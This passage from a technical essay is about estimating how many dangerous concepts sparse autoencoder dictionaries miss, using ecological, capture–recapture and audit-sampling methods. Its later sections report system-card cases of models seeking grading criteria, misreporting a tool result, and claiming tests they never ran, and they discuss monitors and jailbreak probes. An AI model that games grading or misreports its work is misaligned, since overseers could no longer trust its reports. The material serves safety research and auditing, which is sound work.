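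Favaro and Naulet tested a milder version of this problem, using a "double Zipf" distribution with a tail index of 0.5 for the most common species and 0.4 for the rest. They drew 1,000 observations and forecast the results of a search 50 times as long. When the index changed early in the list of species, the estimator gave the lower index and the forecast was good. When it changed later, the estimator gave about 0.5, although new species were appearing at the rate implied by 0.4, and the forecast was poor. When it changed later still, the error fell again, but only because the simulated search was too short to reach the second part of the tail.

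There is a real risk that forecasts for dictionaries will be too high. The rarest features fell below the fitted line in the dictionaries measured by Ayonrinde and by Peter and Søgaard, and Gao and colleagues described a roughly lognormal shape.

Favaro and Naulet warn that data can easily refute a power law but never confirm it with certainty, so support for it has to come from knowledge of how the data arose. Nothing known about how autoencoders are trained seems to guarantee that the rarest features follow a power law.

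As a partial check, Eriksson suggests treating the first part of the data as the whole search and forecasting the rest. Reviewers could use the first 10,000 texts to forecast the other 90,000. When Eriksson ran this kind of test on messages from a social network, the forecasts looked completely different depending on whether the messages were in their true order or shuffled, so the messages were clearly not independent draws from one source. For features, the check would cover only those common enough to appear in the 100,000 texts, and would miss the rarer ones, down to those that appear in one text in eight million.

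### Intervals that nearly always miss

A forecast that avoids the power law can still be unreliable, because the smoothed Good–Toulmin estimator's confidence intervals can almost always miss the true value when the tail is heavy. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals for four of the Zipf distributions in Eriksson's simulations, each with a different rank exponent *s*.

| Rank exponent *s* | Tail index 1/*s* | Smoothed Good–Toulmin, twice as much further data | Smoothed Good–Toulmin, five times as much | Eriksson's weights, five times as much |
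|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 76.7% | 0.7% | 94.9% |
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 85.9% | 14.9% | 95.7% |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 91.4% | 56.0% | 94.8% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 93.4% | 89.7% | 95.2% |

For *s* = 1 and five times as much further data, the smoothed estimator's interval did not contain the true number more than 99% of the time. For American surnames, which are not exactly Zipfian, this happened in practically every run. The intervals account for chance variation but not for bias, and smoothing causes a large bias when many rare species remain. Eriksson's weights kept the bias negligible in these tests, but there is no proof that they always will.

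The rank exponents measured for Gemma 2 2B, 1.00 to 1.20, fall in the part of the table where the smoothed intervals do worst. The invented catch has a tail index of 0.5, the same as the last row, where those intervals do fairly well. A team cannot count on its own catch being so favorable, and since it can use Eriksson's weights instead, it has little reason to use the smoothed estimator for such a forecast.

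On Eriksson's real collections, the simple ratio *K*₁/*S* usually did better than Favaro and Naulet's estimator. But the power-law forecasts were not clearly better than the new weights even for long searches, where theory favors them. How well the power law fits each collection probably matters more than the guaranteed range.

### How many microbes are there?

Microbiologists have sampled only a tiny part of Earth's microbial population, and their estimates of its total diversity differ by a factor of about a million. In 2016 Kenneth Locey and Jay Lennon estimated that Earth has around a trillion microbial species, by combining a lognormal model with scaling laws that describe how the number of species grows with the number of individuals. *A census-based estimate of Earth's bacterial and archaeal diversity* later put the number of bacterial and archaeal groups at around a million.

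Both sides accept a lognormal distribution but disagree on the total, mainly because they fit the distribution to different data and extend it differently. Locey and Lennon fitted individual communities and used scaling laws to extrapolate to the whole planet. The census fitted the curve to thousands of samples from hundreds of environments together and used no scaling law. It supports an earlier criticism that Locey and Lennon's extrapolation had no predictive power.

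The reply, *More support for Earth's massive microbiome*, tested the scaling laws on the census's own data and found that they held. The number of species grew as the 0.51 power of the number of DNA reads, compared with 0.47 in an earlier dataset. That small difference by itself changes the estimate about sixfold when the laws are extended over 20 orders of magnitude. A good fit within the data also doesn't show that the law holds far outside them, which was the point in dispute.

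Fishman and Lennon (2023), in *Macroevolutionary constraints on global microbial diversity*, looked for another kind of evidence by modeling how species form and die out over four billion years. Assuming constant rates, they found that more than a trillion species is feasible. This helps answer the charge that the number is absurd, but it does not rule out a million species. They also note that estimates still span many orders of magnitude.

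Even comparisons between two populations can go wrong. Haegeman and colleagues constructed one community with one-twentieth as many species as another, but with more species common enough to appear in a sample. Its Chao estimate was almost ten times the estimate for the richer community. Two laboratories that compared Chao estimates for their dictionaries could likewise conclude that the dictionary with far more dangerous features had fewer.

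Haegeman and colleagues recommend diversity measures that give more weight to common species. Simpson diversity, one such measure, is the number of equally common species that would give the same probability that two random individuals belong to one species. For the invented catch it is about seven, because a few features account for most of the 286 meetings. Simpson diversity is easy to estimate because rare features hardly affect it, which also makes it of little use to someone looking for rare dangerous features.

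### Which estimates survive heavy tails

Adding the 1,000 features that each fire on one text in a billion shows how much each quantity depends on the rare features that the reviewers cannot see.

| Quantity | Estimate from the invented catch | What the 1,000 features add to the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Missing mass | 20 firings per 100,000 texts | 0.1 firings per 100,000 texts |
| New features in 100,000 more texts | 16 | 0.1 |
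| Lower bound on the total | 80 | Nothing, since the bound stays true |
| New features in 9.9 million more texts | 360, if the power law holds | About 10 |
| Total | No estimate without further assumptions | 1,000 |

The missing mass remains the most reliable estimate when most features are rare, because the extra features add almost nothing to it. But heavy tails make it fall slowly as the search grows. Under a power law it is proportional to *n*^(α−1), where *n* is the number of texts searched, so halving it takes four times as many texts when α is 0.5 and about 59 times as many when α is 0.83.

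Forecasts for a second search are nearly as safe if it is no longer than the first, because a feature too rare to appear in the first search is also unlikely to appear in the second. With Eriksson's weights, a team can forecast a search a few times as long as the first, but the intervals are wider.

Lower bounds hold for any tail, apart from sampling error, but they can be far too low. Under a power law, the search soon finds more dangerous features than the bound. Power-law forecasts extend much further and could be useful for planning, as long as the team reports them for several values of α and for a tail that ends early.

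When most features are rare, the texts alone cannot provide an upper limit on the total number of dangerous features. Reading more texts would only leave the same problem with even rarer features.

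## What does the dictionary itself leave out?

The model may also represent dangerous concepts that the dictionary lacks, and neither sampling entries at random nor running more texts through the model would reveal them. Researchers have looked for these gaps by checking dictionaries against lists of things a model has learned, by comparing dictionaries from separate training runs, and by studying the part of the model's activity that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

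### London boroughs and chemical elements

Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough and, for many of them, dozens of streets. Yet when Templeton and colleagues searched the model's largest dictionary, they found features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

To search for a concept, they gave the model a short phrase naming it, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five most active features on the last token. The model then wrote a description of each feature, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. A feature for mid-20th-century physicists would not count as a Feynman feature, but one for those physicists and "especially" Feynman would barely count. A borough's feature could fail this test because its description was poor or because it ranked outside the top five, so the true share of boroughs with a feature may be a little above 60%.

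The same search covered 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruit and vegetables. Templeton and colleagues chose single words with few other meanings and counted how often each one occurred in text similar to the dictionaries' training data. Common concepts nearly always had a feature, and very rare ones seldom did. The frequency at which half the concepts had their own feature was similar in all four categories. In each of the three dictionaries, it was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. The largest dictionary had 12 million live features, so its threshold was a little less than one occurrence in 12 million tokens.

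By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with around a billion live features, more than 80 times as many. A particular technique for culturing a pathogen might well be that rare. If an autoencoder needs a fixed number of examples of a concept to learn it, the amount of training text must also grow in proportion to the number of features. The compute required is roughly proportional to the product of the two, so it would rise about 7,000-fold.

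The rule comes from three dictionaries for one layer of one model, and a billion features is far outside their range of sizes. It is also unclear whether the rule depends on how often a concept appears in the dictionaries' training text or in Claude 3 Sonnet's. The two texts closely resembled each other, so the test could not separate their effects.

A concept without its own feature may still be present in the rebuilt activations, because several features can represent it together. For example, Templeton and colleagues note that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. In the same way, a feature for respiratory viruses and one for making something spread faster could together represent work on a more contagious virus, although neither is labeled as dangerous.

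### When common concepts use up the entries

The frequency threshold makes sense if training assigns a dictionary's entries to the most common concepts first. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath model this mathematically. In the simplest version, every concept is either present or absent and has a single direction, so one entry represents it fully and a second adds nothing. The best dictionary of *m* entries therefore has one for each of the *m* most common concepts, and a dictionary ten times as long covers ten times as many.

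Other concepts take a continuous range of values, which the model may arrange around a circle or on another curved surface, called a feature manifold. When Michaud and colleagues trained small autoencoders on points from a circle, adding entries kept reducing the training loss slightly, because each entry could cover a narrower arc. The loss stopped improving only after dozens of entries were representing the circle. In a real dictionary, those entries would be unavailable for rarer concepts.

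Suppose the concept at rank *r* has a frequency proportional to 1/*r*^*s*, where *s* is the rank exponent, and that giving a concept *n* entries reduces its loss in proportion to 1/*n*^*g*. (The paper writes 1 + α for *s*, but its α is not the tail index.) Training does best when one more entry would help every concept equally. This happens when the number of entries for the concept at rank *r* is proportional to

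*r*^(−*s*/(1 + *g*))

If *g* is larger than *s* − 1, this falls slowly with rank, and the number of concepts found grows in proportion to *m*. If *g* is smaller, the common concepts take most of the entries, and the number found grows only in proportion to

*m*^((1 + *g*)/*s*)

With *s* = 1.5 and *g* = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as long finds only five times as many concepts. In a simulation with *s* = 1.5, a single continuous concept was enough to cause the problem. A dictionary with 100 million entries found just 3 million concepts because nearly all the other entries went to the most common concept.

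Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real dictionaries behave like this, but most of their evidence suggests that dictionaries for language models do not. When they varied the strength of an artificial concept as well as its position, which is probably more realistic, the autoencoder stopped improving after about two entries per dimension. Thousands of entries on one manifold would have nearly parallel directions, and dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B contained very few such pairs. In the one dictionary they examined closely, one entry in each pair was dead.

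The measured firing frequencies support the same conclusion. In two Gemma dictionaries, frequency fell with rank at exponents of 0.57 and 0.74. By Michaud and colleagues' own definition, the slope of that curve is *s*, although they read these numbers as estimates of *s* − 1. If *s* is below 1, discovery keeps pace with dictionary size for any positive *g*. With the exponents of 1.00 to 1.20 that Peter and Søgaard measured, discovery would slow down only if *g* were below 0.2.

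The threshold found for Claude 3 Sonnet fits both cases, so it doesn't settle the question. If discovery keeps pace, the rarest concept found has a frequency proportional to 1/*m*^*s*, which is 1/*m* under Zipf's law. If discovery is slow, that frequency is proportional to 1/*m*^(1 + *g*), which is also close to 1/*m* when *g* is small.

### Training runs as repeated surveys

Ecologists who cannot count every member of a population often survey it twice and estimate its size from the overlap, a method called capture–recapture. In its simplest form, they might mark 100 fish, return them to the pond, and later catch another 100. If 42 of those have marks, then marked fish apparently make up about 42% of the population, and the pond should contain about 100/0.42, or 238, fish.

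Each random start gives a different dictionary, so separate training runs look like separate surveys of a model's features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features on one layer of Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They paired the features one to one so that their directions agreed as closely as possible, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for a right angle. They counted a feature as shared if the cosine was at least 0.7 for both the direction the encoder uses to detect it and the direction the decoder uses to rebuild it.

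By this test, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. The fish pond calculation then gives 32,768/0.42, or about 78,000 features in all.

That estimate assumes that every feature has the same chance of appearing in a run. Paulo and Belrose later trained nine dictionaries, which tests this assumption. If each feature had a 42% chance of reappearing in any other run, the share absent from all eight others would be 0.58⁸, or 1.3%. The actual share was about 35%, or roughly 11,500 features per dictionary. Together, the nine dictionaries contained about 103,000 features found in only one run, more than the estimated total of 78,000. The share of such features fell slowly with more runs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline much better than one that continues to zero.

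The comparison with a pond is even less convincing for larger dictionaries. Larger catches from the same pond should overlap more, but for Pythia 160M, the overlap between runs fell as the dictionaries grew. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 features per dictionary, the overlap was only 30%, which would imply a total of about 437,000 features. The estimate seems to depend on the size of the dictionary at least as much as on anything in the model.

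The features without a match have lower-scoring labels on average, but some have very good labels, so they are not all noise. One such feature responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.865 out of 1, compared with an average of 0.72, yet the feature paired with it in the other run responded to something unrelated. A single dictionary therefore probably lacks some readable features that another run would have found, and a dangerous feature could be among them.

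### Features that nearly always return

The simple calculation fails because some features reappear across training runs much more reliably than others. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries for GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. However, about 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

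The estimated total number of features depends almost entirely on those that hardly ever recur. Very rare features cause the same difficulty for the Chao estimate. Each dictionary has about 1,600 features that almost never return. If each has at most a 5% chance of appearing in a run, there must be at least 32,000 of them to supply 1,600 per run. If the chance is one in a thousand, there must be 1.6 million. Dividing the dictionary's 16,384 features by the average of 0.75 therefore gives too low a total, about 22,000.

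It may also be wrong to count these unstable features as separate things in the model. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known features in a 32-dimensional space, with 80 spread through the whole space and the other 20 in one plane. Dictionaries recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but a feature learned in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. Each run recovered the plane but represented it with different directions, which is possible because many sets of directions can accurately describe the same plane.

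Something similar seems to happen in GPT-2. The unstable features occupy an effective 59% to 65% of the layer's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. The main directions among one run's unstable features also describe another run's unstable features almost as well as the second run's own main directions do. The unstable features from different runs therefore span nearly the same region along different axes, so the overlap between dictionaries partly measures an arbitrary choice of axes. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that they have demonstrated this mechanism but have not proved that it produces every unstable feature.

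*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) supports this explanation with a different method. Li trained dictionaries for two neighboring layers of Pythia-70M from several random starts. Only 20% of the directions in one dictionary could be reproduced with a single direction from another. Li also measured how strongly each feature in the first layer affects each feature in the next. Translating one run's features into combinations of a few features from another run reproduced 57% of this pattern of effects, compared with 22% for a one-to-one match. Much of what looks missing from a second dictionary is therefore present as a combination of features.

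*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) reports that features with many close neighbors in their own dictionary are more likely to reappear in other runs. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a crowded region should leave more freedom to choose axes. They also found that matched pairs usually fire on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-closest direction. A match is therefore normally the same feature, not just some direction in the same region. This makes it more reasonable to treat stable features as real units, and shared planes may explain less of the instability than the artificial data suggest.

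Even a good match in direction doesn't guarantee that two features do the same thing. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) removed a feature from an image model's activations, then separately removed that feature's best match from another training run. The two removals had nearly the same effect on the model's output for 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the dictionary. Many of the pairs were poor matches. A rule that required a cosine of at least 0.96 for the decoder directions and 0.71 for the encoder directions correctly predicted whether the effects would match for at least 96.6% of pairs. If language models are similar, a decoder cosine threshold of 0.7 is too lenient, and runs share fewer features than the published overlaps suggest.

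#### Training length and sparsity

The overlap also depends on how researchers train the dictionary, even for the same model. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several designs on one layer of GPT-2, all with 16,384 features.

| What keeps the dictionary sparse | Features active per token | Variation in the activations rebuilt | Features that nearly always reappear | Features that almost never reappear |
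|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on active features | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| Learned threshold for each feature | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| Fixed number of active features | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5.3% |
| Fixed number of active features | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |
| Fixed number of active features | 80 | 90% | 50% | 11.8% |

The sparsity penalty, which Templeton and colleagues used for Claude 3 Sonnet, gives by far the most reproducible features but the least accurate reconstruction. When the number of active features is fixed instead, raising that number improves the reconstruction but makes the features less reproducible.

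Lim and colleagues found a much sharper drop when more features were active per token. They trained three dictionaries of 8,192 features for Pythia-70M at each setting. After a billion tokens, 64% of features reappeared in both other runs with 64 active per token, 56% with 128, and 3% with 256. Dead features explain only part of the drop at 256, because only 16% of the live features reappeared.

Longer training makes more features stable across runs, up to a point. In the setting with 64 active features, Lim and colleagues set aside features that reappeared in only one of the two other runs. Of the rest, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion. Gerasimov and colleagues extended training to 10 billion tokens, and the share of unstable features leveled off at about 8%. A capture–recapture estimate would therefore fall as training continued, even though the language model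 had not changed. All these runs received their training text in the same order, which probably increased the overlap between them.

So the overlap between runs doesn't give a believable total, but combining several runs can produce a better dictionary than using one. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of separate runs, dropped near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the features that recurred most often. After brief further training, this dictionary rebuilt the activations about as well as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features.

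This method may miss rare dangers, because unstable features fire less often and the pooled dictionary discards most of them. Removing unstable features from the model does little harm to its predictions on average, even when researchers remove four times as many of them as stable features to allow for the difference in frequency. But a feature that fires once in a million tokens has a tiny average effect, whatever it does on that one token.

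### What the autoencoder fails to rebuild

Concepts that the dictionary lacks should also contribute to the reconstruction error, which is the difference between the model's activations and the autoencoder's reconstruction of them. This error can be large. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries left up to 35% of the variation in the activations unexplained.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, by Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), treats the error at each token as a sum of three parts:

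error = missing features + dense part + introduced error

The missing features have their own directions, like those in the dictionary, but the autoencoder has not learned them. The dense part is whatever in the activations is not a sum of a few directions, such as random noise. The introduced error consists of the autoencoder's mistakes about the directions and strengths of the features it did learn.

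A linear formula, which computes fixed weighted sums of the activations, can help separate the error due to missing features from the error due to the autoencoder's own mistakes. If a missing feature's direction is nearly at right angles to the others, the formula can detect that feature in the activations and predict its share of the error. No linear formula can exactly predict the autoencoder's own mistakes, because they depend on which features it switched on or off.

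Engels and colleagues fitted these formulas for hundreds of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 dictionaries on 150,000 tokens and tested them on another 97,000. The formulas predicted 15% to 72% of the variation in the error, and the share was lower for larger dictionaries, as one would expect if they lack fewer features. A simpler formula that predicted only the error's squared length accounted for 70% to 95% of the variation in that squared length. This also suggests missing features, because the squared length of a sum of a few nearly perpendicular directions is almost a linear function of the sum.

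The part of the error that linear formulas cannot predict seems to contain fewer missing features than the part they can. Its length is harder to predict. When Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each part, the one trained on the linear part left 54% of the variation unexplained, compared with 59% for the other. Labels for features from the linear part were also about five percentage points more accurate. These differences are modest, so the remainder may well contain some missing features too.

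They tested the method on activations rebuilt by an autoencoder, whose features they knew. They hid some of the features and added noise to imitate the dense part and the introduced error. The method's estimates correlated with the amount of noise at 0.98 for the dense part and 0.90 for the introduced error. The method did not work when they used random directions instead of learned ones. Its results therefore depend on the missing features being arranged much like the known ones, which nobody can check directly.

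Larger dictionaries reduce only part of the error. In the middle layers of the two Gemma models, the linear part shrank as the dictionaries grew, but the nonlinear part stayed about the same even when they were much larger. Larger and smaller dictionaries also had their largest errors on the same tokens. Extending the trends suggests that even a huge dictionary would leave some linear error. A better procedure for choosing which features to switch on cut the total error by 3% to 5% but barely changed the nonlinear part, so a weak encoder alone does not explain that part.

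The size of the error does not determine how many concepts are missing. Like the missing mass, it gives more weight to features that fire often, and it also depends on how strongly they fire. Suppose, for illustration, that 300 known features are active on each token and account for 65% of the variation, and that missing features account for another 10%. If all firings contribute equally, about 46 missing features fire on each token. That rate could come from a few hundred common features, or from about 550 million that each fire on one token in 12 million. A dangerous concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would add almost nothing to the average error, so even a very small error would not rule it out.

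Training a dictionary on text from a narrower field can recover some of what a general dictionary misses. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared Gemma 2 9B dictionaries trained on clinical text with general ones. The clinical dictionaries had a smaller reconstruction error on clinical text, and linear formulas could predict less of that error. The general dictionaries had apparently missed features that an autoencoder could learn.

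The frequency threshold may explain why this works, if the threshold depends on how often a concept occurs in the dictionary's own training text. A laboratory technique that occurs once in a billion tokens of general text might occur once in 100,000 tokens of specialized biology papers. A dictionary trained on those papers would then need only about 100,000 live features, instead of a billion, to have an even chance of including the technique.

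## How should labeling be organized so that the unread part can be estimated?

Researchers have found most of the known dangerous features by searching where such features seem likely to be, for example by training a dictionary on specialized text. The number found this way is a minimum for how many exist. To estimate how many the search missed, a team also needs to read some entries chosen at random, or test what share of dangerous features the search finds.

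### How researchers search for dangerous features

The simplest method is a targeted prompt. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a text about a subject and looked at the features most active on it. Many of these respond to grammar, punctuation or particular words, so the team often used several prompts on one subject and kept only the features active on all of them. They also wrote contrasting prompts without the concept and dropped features that fired on those. After finding an interesting feature, they could look at its neighbors, the entries with the most similar directions.

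A small autoencoder trained on text from one field can also learn to rebuild only what the general dictionary gets wrong there, so it doesn't have to use entries for verbs or punctuation. But its features form a new dictionary, so finding dangerous ones does not reduce the number of unread entries in the old one.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report for Claude Opus 4.6, describes a dictionary for a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. An automated pipeline built pairs of contrasting texts, which the researchers used to find features for concepts chosen beforehand, including deception, distress and awareness of being evaluated. They then monitored these features on some of the transcripts from the later stages of training. One class of evaluation-awareness features fired for genuine reasons on about one in 1,000 reinforcement-learning transcripts. This frequency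 covers only features the team already knew, so it can't be used to estimate the missing mass.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a larger version of this search. The list now included unsafe behavior and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating), and the researchers added features they had noticed in individual transcripts. They flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% for a calibration set. A Claude model then grouped the flagged transcripts, and the pipeline discarded groups that only involved reading about the concept or writing fiction. People reviewed the most worrying of the remaining groups. In one flagged transcript, a feature for strategic manipulation fired while the model searched the file system for the criteria used to grade its work.

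With this threshold, each feature flags about 1% of transcripts even if the transcripts are no different from the calibration set. A hundred unrelated features would together flag about 63% of them, so the number of flags doesn't measure how much misbehavior there is.

The search also found a feature whose label doesn't describe a danger, one for guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing. It fired when the model had to delete some files but had no tool to do so and emptied them instead. In the Opus 4.6 assessment, features for deception fired after the model reported a tool's answer as 491 when the tool had returned 492. Anthropic traced the causes of the answer and found that the model had already computed the correct result, 491, before calling the tool. An intention to deceive apparently didn't contribute to the answer, although the model seemed to represent its report as misleading afterwards.

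Anthropic's *System Cards* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, and for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, describe a different tool used in later assessments, a natural language autoencoder, which translates the activations at a token into a short written description. In one example, an early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the new opponent won decisively in its tests. The model had run no tests, and the descriptions of its activations mentioned an invented experiment.

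This tool has no list of entries, so there is no fixed number of unread ones to estimate. Anthropic also applied it to transcripts that other monitoring had flagged as concerning. That is a sensible way to investigate known problems, but it cannot show how common similar internal states are in unflagged transcripts.

### What are dictionaries good for?

Most of these searches begin with a concept someone already has in mind. *Position*, a paper by Peng, Movva and colleagues for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that autoencoders are especially good at discovering unknown concepts but less effective for acting on known ones, and that this distinction separates the method's successes from a series of negative results.

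Some of those negative results came from Google DeepMind in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether dictionary features could detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safety training. They compared the features with a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations, with weights learned from labeled examples. The probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of jailbreaks it wasn't trained on. The best single feature did worse. Classifiers that combined several features were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of requests but less reliable than the probe on new ones. The team had expected them to be more reliable than the probe on new kinds.

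In the same experiment, the team discovered from the features that the harmful and harmless training requests differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, which a classifier could have used as a shortcut. They fixed the data but suspected that simpler methods would also have found the problem in time.

Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the test gives little evidence of whether a dictionary is complete. Even if a dictionary broke the activations completely into understandable parts, classifiers built on a few of those parts might not beat a linear probe. The objection seems right, but Marks also agreed that people who had hoped for enumerative safety should lower their expectations a good deal.

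A probe is probably the better monitor for a danger that a team can illustrate with examples. The stronger reason to read a dictionary is to find dangers that nobody has examples of yet. Peng and colleagues may well be right that dictionaries are good for this, but discovering unknown concepts is much easier than showing that none remain.

### Why an aimed search barely lowers the bound

Suppose a targeted search of the invented dictionary's 12 million live features produces 120,000 suspects. The team reads all of them and finds 200 dangerous features. It then reads a random 12,000 of the other 11.88 million and finds none.

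Each dangerous feature that the search missed had one chance in 990 of being in the random sample. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the number still unread is

3 × 11,880,000/12,000 = 2,970

A random sample of 12,000 features contained no dangerous ones, which gave an upper bound of about 3,000 on the number remaining. The team then read 120,000 more features through search, which lowered the bound by only 1% because it removed 1% of the entries from the list. If the team had instead read 120,000 features at random and found none dangerous, the bound would have been about 298.

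Depending on how good the search was, its 200 finds could be 95% of the dangerous features or 7% of them, and the bound has to hold in both cases. A team that wants to find dangerous features should still spend most of its effort on searching, but it needs a different kind of reading to learn how many are left.

### An audit set kept apart from the search

The most direct remedy is to draw a random audit set before the search begins and read it just as carefully, whatever the search turns up. Afterwards, the team looks at the part of the audit set that the search did not flag. If this part contains *n* features, *x* of them dangerous, and the search left *N* features unflagged in the whole dictionary, then

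dangerous features missed ≈ *N* · *x*/*n*

Suppose the audit set has 12,000 features and three are dangerous, two of which the search flagged. One miss among the roughly 11,880 unflagged features gives an estimate of about 1,000 missed dangerous features in the dictionary, with a very wide 95% interval of about 25 to 5,600. The audit also suggests that the search finds two thirds of dangerous features, but with only three cases, the interval for that share is 9% to 99%.

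The audit has to stay separate from the search because the searchers could otherwise use its results. If they look up the neighbors of a dangerous feature from the audit set, they may usefully find others like it, but they cannot then count the original feature as one that the search would have found. Readers should also not know which features come from the audit, or they may read the suspects more attentively.

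Repeating the audit until a sample contains no dangerous features would defeat its purpose. If the dictionary has 1,000 dangerous features, a random sample of 12,000 contains none 37% of the time. A team that draws five such samples has a 90% chance of getting at least one with none, and if it reports only that one, its bound of 3,000 no longer has 95% confidence. Calculating the bound from all the samples combined avoids this problem.

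### Strata by firing frequency

A simple random sample may by chance contain too few features of some kind. Stratified sampling prevents this by dividing the dictionary into groups, called strata, and drawing a separate random sample from each. If stratum *h* has *N*ₕ features and the team reads *n*ₕ of them and finds *x*ₕ dangerous, the estimated total is

*M* ≈ Σ *N*ₕ · *x*ₕ/*n*ₕ

Firing frequency is a natural basis for strata because a program can measure it without anyone reading a label.

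The standard rule for dividing the readings makes *n*ₕ proportional to *N*ₕ√(πₕ/*c*ₕ), where πₕ is the expected share of dangerous features in the stratum and *c*ₕ is the cost of one reading. Suppose, in another invented example, that the rarer six million features include 2,400 dangerous ones and the more common six million include 600. If all readings cost the same, the rule assigns 8,000 of the 12,000 readings to the rare half and 4,000 to the common half. The standard error of the total is then about 1,640, only 5% lower than the 1,730 or so from an equal split. If a rare feature costs four times as much to read as a common one, the rule divides the readings equally.

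The unequal division also raises the upper bound when labeling finds no dangerous features. Each reading in the common half now represents 1,500 features instead of 1,000, so that half could contain as many as 4,500 dangerous ones.

Strata are more useful for features that are hard to label. In the earlier example, 30% of the sample fired too rarely to be labeled reliably, which left about 3.6 million features without any bound. If the team can identify these features by how often they fire, it can make them a stratum, draw 1,000 at random and find or write text that activates each one. If all 1,000 were harmless, the bound for this stratum would be 10,800 dangerous features. This bound is weak, but it would cover the features that the original sample left out.

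### Reading suspicious features more often

A team may have a rough idea of how suspicious each feature is, for example from how close its direction is to those of known dangerous features. It can then give suspicious features a higher chance of selection, as long as it records the chance for each one. Horvitz and Thompson showed in 1952 how to correct for this. If feature *j* had probability *p*ⱼ of being in the sample,

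*M* ≈ Σ 1/*p*ⱼ

where the sum covers the dangerous features in the sample. A feature with one chance in 200 of selection counts for 200.

Suppose the team reads one in 200 of the 1.2 million most suspicious features in the invented dictionary, and one in 1,800 of the other 10.8 million. That is 6,000 readings from each group. If it finds nine dangerous features in the suspicious group and one in the other, the estimate is

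9 × 200 + 1 × 1,800 = 3,600

A team that ignored the weights would multiply ten finds by 1,000 and get 10,000.

Half of the estimate comes from one dangerous feature that hardly looked suspicious. Without it, the estimate would have been 1,800, and the standard error is about 1,900. Even if labeling had found no dangerous features in the less suspicious group, the upper bound for that group would have been 5,400, well above the 3,000 from a simple random sample. Unequal sampling therefore helps to estimate the total when suspicion is a good guide to danger, but makes it harder to rule out dangerous features that don't look suspicious.

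### A cheap reading of everything, then a check on what it cleared

Machine labels are cheap enough to give every feature a quick reading. Careful readers can then check all the features that the machine flags and a random sample of those it clears. If they confirm *C* flagged features as dangerous, and find *x* dangerous ones among *n* of the *N* cleared features,

*M* ≈ *C* + *N* · *x*/*n*

Suppose the invented dictionary has 3,000 dangerous features, and the machine flags 70% of them and 1% of the harmless ones. It flags about 122,000 features in total, and careful reading confirms that 2,100 of those are dangerous. If the readers also check 12,000 of the features the machine cleared and find one that is dangerous, they estimate that the machine missed about 990, for a total of 3,090 dangerous features.

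Sampling error now affects only the missed features. The standard error of the total is about 940, compared with 1,730 for a random sample of 12,000 without the machine reading. But if the readers check the sampled cleared features and find no dangerous ones, the upper bound on the number remaining is about 2,970, the same as for the aimed search. To reduce that bound to 100, they would have to check about 350,000 cleared features and again find none.

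Lawyers use the same design when they have to hand over all the documents relevant to a lawsuit. After software or a keyword search has selected the likely ones, they read a random sample of the rest, a check called an elusion test. The share of relevant documents in that sample can be misleadingly small. If a million documents include 10,000 relevant ones and a search finds half of them, the 5,000 it misses make up only 0.5% of the remaining documents. Similarly, in the feature example, a rate of one dangerous feature in 12,000 amounts to almost a thousand dangerous features.

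Without such a check, searchers can be badly wrong about their own success. In 1985 Blair and Maron published a test with about 40,000 documents from a lawsuit. The lawyers wanted at least 75% of the relevant documents and kept searching until they believed they had them. Blair and Maron sampled the documents the searches had missed and estimated that the lawyers had found only about 20% of the relevant ones. Different people had described the same events in words the lawyers did not think to search for. A search for deception features that uses only prompts about lying could fail in the same way, by missing a feature for, say, giving an auditor a technically correct but misleading answer.

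Having people read everything does not necessarily find more. Grossman and Cormack reported in 2011 that, on legal search tasks, reviewers who used software found about 77% of the relevant documents on average, while people who read the whole collection found about 59%. People who read features will also miss some dangerous ones, so the check on cleared features needs its own estimate of sensitivity.

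### Testing the search on features already known

A recall test measures what share of dangerous features a search finds by giving it some whose identity the testers already know. If the search finds *k* of *K* test features and *F* others,

*M* ≈ *F* · *K*/*k*

where *M* counts only the genuine features, not the test ones.

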